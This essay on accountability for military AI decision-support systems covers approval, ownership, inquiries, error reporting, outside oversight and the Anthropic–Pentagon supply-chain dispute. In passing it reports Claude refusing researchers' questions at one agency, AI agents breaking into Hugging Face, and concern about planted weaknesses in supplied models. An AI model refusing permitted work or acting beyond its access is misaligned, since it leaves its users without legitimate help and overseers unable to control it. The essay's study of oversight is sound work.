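Before accrediting a model, an agency also needs to know where its training data came from, which other models its developer built on, and who can change it after delivery. These checks are similar to asking about an analyst's employers, debts and foreign contacts before clearing her. If the supplier refuses to disclose any of this information about the model, the agency can test it more heavily, but testing may not reveal a deliberately planted weakness. CETaS (2024), the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, warned that AI from outside companies could bring opaque supply chains and inadequate security testing into British national security work. It found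 that nobody had yet made a concrete proposal for assurance designed for national security bodies.

### A named owner and an officer in the unit

Each system should have an owner, a named person in a specific post, who accepts its remaining risks, decides on updates and can take it out of use. Approval does little good unless someone is responsible for withdrawing it. JSP 936 requires a statement of who is ultimately responsible in each agreed context of use. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must remove it from use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

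The directive also created Responsible AI Senior Officers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) names 17 organisations that have one, including the army, the navy and the ministry's police. These officers make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures and submit an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. They do not own, test or certify particular systems, and they are not responsible for deploying them. For example, the army's senior officer would have to explain why it had no procedure for updates, but not why a detector mistook an ambulance for a lorry. When a system moves to another organisation, the senior officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it.

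The ministry describes its progress as "formative". All the senior officers raised the shortage of qualified staff in their statements, and the ministry calls it the most significant challenge. Some organisations also lacked the expertise to buy AI well and wanted more consistent contract terms. An owner who can't judge a supplier's evidence can still sign an approval, but the signature only identifies whom to question afterwards. Military postings make this worse because an officer may move on before the system he approved fails, so the handover needs a written record of the risks he accepted.

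Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed placing Responsible AI officers inside military units. *Laying the Groundwork* compares them to the staff who run a unit's safety programme. They would pass on new guidance, teach colleagues the basics, report incidents and reduce risks locally. The ministry says early British examples have worked well, though it gives no figures.

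These officers could notice problems that a distant owner would miss. An officer who hears three analysts complain about a detector on hazy mornings can warn the rest of the unit the same day. But she may be junior to the commander who wants to keep using it, so she needs a way to report concerns without going through him. The British scheme gives such officers a route to the senior officer. Maven, with 100,000 users, would need 500 of these officers if each could look after 200 users.

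### Handlers and working dogs

Wood compares models to working dogs, which are also opaque and cannot be held accountable for what they do. In this comparison, the handler is accountable for the decision to release the dog. Police forces and armies commonly certify a dog and its handler as a pair for a task such as finding explosives, and retest them periodically.

Wood prefers the comparison with dogs to two others that military writers have used. Some compare unpredictable systems to child soldiers, but he thinks this exaggerates how unpredictable a usable system may be and brings in the separate wrong of recruiting children. Others compare a person working with a machine to a centaur, half human and half horse. He objects that this presents the machine as an extension of the person, when it can carry out processes without her and even against her intentions. A dog handler directs a separate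 creature and has to watch for when it might go wrong.

The comparison also explains why approval should be narrow. Wood imagines two Labradors, one trained to retrieve on a hunt and the other to guide a blind person. Both will fetch an object when told to, but the first will race over any obstacle while the second will put its owner's safety first. A buyer who knew only that both dogs could fetch might choose the wrong one. Wood adds that a buyer can't expect a trained dog to obey at once, and that buying a trained AI system doesn't make an army ready to use it. He would also give handlers a say in any retraining after a mistake.

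Wood acknowledges some of the ways dogs differ from software. He wants handlers to know their systems well but worries that they will grow attached to them, citing a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. An analyst is unlikely to risk her life for a scoring model, but she might defend one she helped train when she should report its errors. Wood also concedes that familiarity with an animal does not always make people good at predicting its behavior. Similarly, a user can know a system well and still misjudge when it will fail, and Wood accepts that handlers need some technical knowledge too.

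The greatest difference is scale. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 uses. A handler who used the system ten times a day would meet it about once every 1,000 days. If 100,000 people each used the same model ten times a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day across the armed forces. Yet nearly all of them would see no problem that day, and would conclude from their experience that the model was safe.

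No individual user can therefore be the handler in the full sense, so the work has to be divided. The owner would take part in training and testing and answer for the model's known weaknesses. The Responsible AI officer would learn how the model behaves in local conditions and combine her colleagues' observations. The analyst and the commander would decide whether to act on a particular output, as a handler decides whether to release the dog. This keeps the best part of Wood's model, that somebody always has to justify the release. But a dog's handler knows everything that matters about the dog, while here three or four people each know a part, so they have to share what they know. Incident reports are the obvious way to do so.

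### A desert system in a city

Suppose the British army has approved a model to detect vehicles in open desert, using daylight video from one type of drone. The fighting moves into a city, and an intelligence officer uses the model to look for military buildings in satellite photographs. The developer also trained it on some buildings, so it returns labels and scores. But the task, region and data source are all new, and nobody has tested the model on any of them.

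An analyst certified only for desert vehicles would probably object that she had never worked on buildings, but the detector will score almost any image it receives unless engineers have built in a limit. The simplest safeguard is therefore to build one in, and JSP 936 allows limits of place, time or function. Engineers could switch off the building labels and block output for images from outside the approved region until the owner renews the approval.

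If the software has no such lock, the rule on re-use should stop the request. Before anyone re-uses a model, the person who owns the risk must know enough about its assumptions, known errors and intended domain to understand the danger. The detector's file would contain no test on buildings, cities or satellite photographs, so the risk owner should refuse until testers had supplied one. The duty to monitor the operating environment also applies, but a monthly check might come after the first strikes. In an American headquarters, the principle of well-defined uses also supports refusal, though staff might find no specific step that requires someone to check.

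If the detector marks a bakery as a command post and an aircraft destroys it, the person who should answer first depends on where the safeguards failed:

| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The intelligence officer knew the limits and ignored them | The intelligence officer |
| The owner never told the unit about the limits | The owner |
| The approval covered "object detection" without any limits | The approving official |
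| The supplier switched on building labels in an update without telling the army | The supplier, and the owner if he installed the update untested |
| The army issued the system without any approval | The official who issued it, and the head of the organisation |

The commander is accountable in every case for acting on the label. Even without a special rule, he could have asked whether anyone had tested the detector on buildings, just as he would ask whether an analyst who had just arrived from the desert had experience with buildings.

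In the last case, perhaps nobody broke a rule. That would make discipline difficult, but accountability would still require an explanation. If the detector arrived as part of a larger platform and no official decided to issue it for this purpose, the head of the organisation that runs the platform is responsible. JSP 936 requires heads of organisations to make adequate arrangements for the AI their staff use, so the head would have to explain why this was not done.

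## Investigation and outside oversight after use

The head of an organisation may have to explain to a minister why nobody approved a detector for use in a city, while people outside the ministry never learn that anyone used it. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this problem the "double black box", an opaque AI system used inside a secret institution. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes the outer box as the traditional secrecy around national security.

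Military secrecy and the opacity of the scoring model make each other harder to overcome. A judge with a security clearance could read an analyst's secret file and follow her argument, but the clearance wouldn't help him understand how the model produced a score of 0.81. A university engineer might be able to test the model, but the army won't give her the model or the file.

In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book and repeats some of its examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace a model's training data, especially if a contractor trained the model. Members of Congress may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which failures to investigate. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks adds that secrecy lets fewer people examine a policy beforehand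 and helps officials hide their mistakes afterwards.

### Who can look inside

Several bodies can nonetheless look in, with different powers. In the United States they are roughly these:

| Body | What it can compel | What it can publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Department records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | Reports without the secret passages | Nothing, since it only recommends |
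| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Hearings and reports, mostly on unclassified matters | Nothing alone, but Congress can ban a use or refuse money |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, unless secrecy rules exclude it | Judgments, sometimes with redactions | Unlawful conduct, in cases it agrees to hear |
| Ally | Nothing | The findings of its own inquiries | Its own supply of intelligence, bases or forces |

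An inspector general works inside a department but reports to both its head and Congress. The defence secretary can halt an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress why. Just Security, a legal website, describes doubts about the independence of the Pentagon inspector general's office after its head was suddenly dismissed and replaced by someone with ties to the Trump administration.

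The majority on a congressional committee controls its subpoenas. In 2026 the Democrats who asked whether AI contributed to the Minab strike were in the minority, so they mostly sent letters. Democrats will control both houses, and the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

In November President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering Congress and to withhold communications it considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The White House describes the order as protection against congressional overreach, and presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, which keeps their deliberations confidential. A log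 of what Palantir's Maven system showed an analyst would hardly count as a presidential deliberation, but if the company had to consult the White House before handing one over, a congressional committee could spend months in court trying to get even a short log.

Courts can order the government to stop, but they rarely hear cases about strikes. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over a drone strike in Yemen because it considered such decisions a matter for the president and Congress. Courts have revealed more about surveillance. Patel points out that Congress required officials to consider declassifying important rulings by the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The published parts showed how some programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. She takes this as a sign that the government could disclose more about AI than people assume.

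An ally has no right to see American records, but it may supply something the Pentagon needs. If it refused to share imagery until it saw the targeting software's error rates, it might obtain figures that a congressional committee could not. But it would probably have to keep the figures secret.

Deeks wants Congress to restrict high-risk uses of AI by law and make officials report them, much as they report covert operations. Patel objects that such reporting assumes separate, identifiable actions, whereas software in a headquarters may run continuously. If officials reported every query to Maven, a committee would receive too many notices to review, but it would learn almost nothing from a single notice that the army uses Maven. Congress could instead require a report after easily recognised events, such as a strike on a school or the suspension of a model.

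### Safety and accountability inquiries

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety board tries to prevent future crashes. It can promise witnesses, including the aircraft manufacturer's engineers, that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them, as long as they don't lie. A separate accident board gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. It receives the safety board's flight data and maintenance records but not the confidential statements, so it has to question the witnesses again.

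In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled that freedom-of-information law did not oblige the Air Force to release confidential statements given to a safety board. Captain Richard Hoover was seriously injured when he ejected from a fighter whose engine had failed, and he sued companies that had made his ejection equipment. The companies wanted the statements that he and the airman responsible for his parachute had given to the board.

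Both kinds of board could investigate the imagined strike on the warehouse full of irrigation pumps. The safety board would ask why the analyst's decision made sense to her at the time. She might admit that she never opens the link to the source dates because it takes half a minute to load, and that nobody else on her shift opens it either. The log would show that nobody opened the link, but not the reason. The board could then recommend displaying the dates on the first screen.

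The accountability board would ask whether the analyst and her superiors had acted reasonably. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. The analyst could refuse to incriminate herself, but the board could still find out who had lowered the threshold, recommend a reprimand and give the watchman's family a report.

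If the army held only the accountability inquiry, it might never learn about the slow link. The analyst's colleagues would learn to say as little as possible, and the next analyst would use the same screen. If the army held only the safety inquiry, nobody would have to answer for the threshold, and an analyst who confessed to inventing a source would keep her job. The family also could not read the testimony that explained the death.

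Software makes it easier to hold both a safety inquiry and an accountability inquiry, because logs and stored inputs are not confidential testimony and both boards can use them to rerun the case. Testimony from the supplier's engineers is harder to handle. Suppose an engineer tells the safety board that her company knew old database entries inflated the scores. Her statement should stay confidential, but the accountability board must be able to demand the company's test report, or the company could use the safety inquiry to hide it.

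A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. This is broadly correct under the law of armed conflict, but an inquiry that only identified who was responsible would not explain why the tool was wrong.

### Reporting errors that somebody caught

Most wrong recommendations probably never lead to an inquiry because somebody catches them in time, but they can still reveal a dangerous fault. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons about an aborted operation in the Pacific. US Special Operations Command Pacific had reportedly distributed intelligence containing false information generated by AI. Two other Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, apparently had the same case in mind. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use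 to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wrote that the military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship and could have started a war with China.

Neither letter independently establishes what happened, so the senators wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access. If the reports are accurate, the case would not qualify as an incident under a rule that counted only deaths and damage.

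However, a headquarters could not investigate every rejected output. Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations a day, and the staff catch 45 of the 50 that are wrong. They would not keep writing 45 useful reports a day for long. Instead, the software could record each rejection automatically, with a reason that the analyst picks from a short list. She would write a full report only if the error had already passed another reviewer, involved a protected place such as a hospital, or was of a kind that testers had never seen. For example, she would report a clinic labelled as a barracks even if no harm had followed, but would only pick a reason for a hay cart labelled as a lorry.

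Analysts are more likely to report errors to someone who cannot punish them. Pilots in American civil aviation can report near misses to NASA instead of the regulator, and they usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional breach. Analysts in an armed force could similarly report to a safety office outside their chain of command. That office could remove the analyst's name from the report and warn the system's owner, the supplier and every other unit that uses the same model. The supplier should not be the only recipient, because it has a commercial reason to blame the user.

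Outsiders need to know at least how many serious errors a system has made. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Chris Painter, head of the AI evaluation organisation METR, urged government and companies at a Senate hearing to publish more about unwanted behaviour by AI agents. He was discussing agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Armed forces have more to keep secret, but they could publish error counts without revealing where they used the system.

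### When to suspend every copy

A single error can justify suspending a model. If engineers can reproduce the error, every copy of the model will probably make it, and the owner should block the affected use everywhere on the same day. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, regulators did not ground the Boeing 737 Max worldwide until a second crash killed 157 more people.

Errors that nobody can reproduce call for a limit, which the owner should set before use, since nobody will want to stop a popular system in the middle of a campaign. Suppose the army approved a model on the assumption that it makes one serious error in 10,000 uses, and units use it 20,000 times a week. The owner should then expect two serious errors a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of a suspension in any one week would be:

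| | Two errors a week, all reported | Six errors a week, all reported | Six errors a week, half reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend after 4 reports | 14% | 85% | 35% |
| Suspend after 6 reports | 2% | 55% | 8% |

With a limit of four reports, the owner would suspend a sound model about seven times a year. A limit of six would reduce this to about once a year, but the owner would miss a tripled error rate in nearly half the weeks. Under either limit, the owner is much less likely to notice the increase if users report only half the errors, which is a good reason to protect analysts who do report them.

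Suspending a system in wartime has drawbacks too, so a headquarters needs a fallback, such as the previous version or a slower manual procedure that the staff still practise. The owner may also be able to switch off only the faulty function. If a detector confuses clinics with barracks but still finds lorries reliably, the owner could disable its building labels and leave the rest running.

### Civilian-harm offices

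Reports that a strike hit the wrong target often come from outside the armed forces. A relative, a hospital or a monitoring group such as Airwars may report civilian deaths, and civilian-harm staff then compare the report with military records and decide whether it is credible. The family usually needs the staff to accept the report before it can get an acknowledgement or a condolence payment. If the staff reject a correct report, engineers may never learn that the model was wrong. If 20 of 100 strikes hit the wrong target but staff accept reports about only two of them, the recorded error rate is 2 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

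In 2022, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated how well the department had carried it out, and Stars and Stripes (2026) summarises the findings. The department made progress until 2025, for example by setting up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After February 2025, two senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth announced no decision on their proposals, but the department has in effect been shutting down parts of the plan.

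According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, the proposals included eliminating the centre or cutting it heavily, and in May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the legal requirement for the programme. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The Intercept (2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers made a similar complaint to Hegseth in July 2026.

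The military also stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The database could have helped corroborate them. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The report was critical enough to show that the office still finds fault with the department, but an inspector general cannot restore funding.

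### What suppliers keep secret

Investigators may also need documents that belong to a company. Lindelauf and Meerveld explain that suppliers often keep their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage. They suggest that a system could stay closed to the market but open to audit by trusted government partners under strict contractual safeguards. This seems a fair compromise, because an auditor bound to secrecy could not profit from seeing the training data as a rival could. Suppliers also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Patel quotes Deeks's warning that they could be "careless or untruthful" about their training data or misrepresent how reliable their systems are.

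The army has to negotiate access before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract should oblige the supplier to keep old versions of the system, give investigators its logs and test results, announce updates and make its engineers available for questioning. It should also name the outside bodies that may see this material, since the army's right of access does not necessarily extend to a congressional committee.

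Rules on public records help only in part. FedScoop reports that, under US National Archives guidance, agencies should keep AI outputs as records if they rely on them to make decisions. An agency may struggle to comply if it leaves its logs on a supplier's computers and the contract lets the supplier delete them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also use contracts to limit what a customer does with their software, which is how the dispute over Claude began. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon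 declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

The government argued that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited one agency where the model had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. One could also argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful operations to carry out.

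Anthropic replied that it had no malicious intent, that the department had less drastic options, and that the government was violating its rights to free speech and due process. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government kept using Claude after calling it a risk. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

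The courts reached opposite results under the two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also held that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the one in the California case, required malicious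 intent. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's conditions would have provided weak oversight even if the Pentagon had accepted them. A company has no democratic mandate, may not be able to see what users do on a secret network, and cannot give investigators a right to see records by limiting use. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage useful warnings. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes the court's concern as a supplier's potential to "deny, disrupt, or limit" functions that the government considers necessary. A supplier that disabled a detector's building labels after discovering a dangerous fault would also limit a function. A contract could distinguish such cases by requiring the supplier to report dangerous faults and stating who may switch the function off.

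The dispute is also a rough guide to how long it takes to remove a model. The Pentagon made its decision on 3 March and set a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months later, for ending its work with Anthropic. It was replacing a supplier, which takes longer than switching software off in response to an urgent fault. But to stop every copy within a day, an owner would still need a list of the units and products that contain the model.

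### Congress and the defence bill

Congress held hearings on AI and accountability in 2026, but they had produced no new duties for the armed forces by the end of November. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) announced a hearing on 16 September on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. Witnesses there warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission is made up of members of the House of Representatives, but it cannot approve bills.

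The Senate hearing where Painter spoke took place two weeks later and dealt with civilian systems. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Such a rule would not automatically cover the warehouse strike, because the legal protection for military suppliers would still apply unless Congress also changed it.

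The annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Pentagon, is the most obvious place for new rules. In July, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. Negotiators had not finished the fiscal 2027 bill by late November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

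The House and Senate versions of the bill both contained "right to repair" provisions, which would make it easier for the armed services to fix their own equipment. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that major reforms would survive. If an army cannot get repair data from a manufacturer, it will probably find it at least as hard to get training data from the supplier of a decision-support system.

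Congress may also find it harder to learn which systems to ask about, because the Trump administration has revoked an October 2024 national security memorandum that required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year. Patel had wanted agencies to publish summaries of these lists. Warner, Reed and Coons criticised the revocation in their letter.

### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should use methods and data that specialists can audit, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They should also release "appropriate" information about how they carry this out, but each state decides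 what is appropriate.

The Dutch government set up a commission, GC REAIM, as part of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), recommends that armed forces build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. The commission presents its advice as a complement to two UN General Assembly resolutions. Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military AI and requests that the secretary-general collect states' views. Resolution 79/325 sets up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both limited to non-military uses.

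None of these documents gives an investigator, a court or a victim's family the right to see a record. A state can endorse the 2023 declaration and still refuse to disclose whether it used AI to choose a target. Deeks doubts that states will agree on anything stronger, because they disagree about which rules are appropriate. Patel replies that such agreements often take decades. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and approved the text of the binding covenant on civil and political rights 18 years later. It took another ten years for enough states to join for the covenant to take effect.
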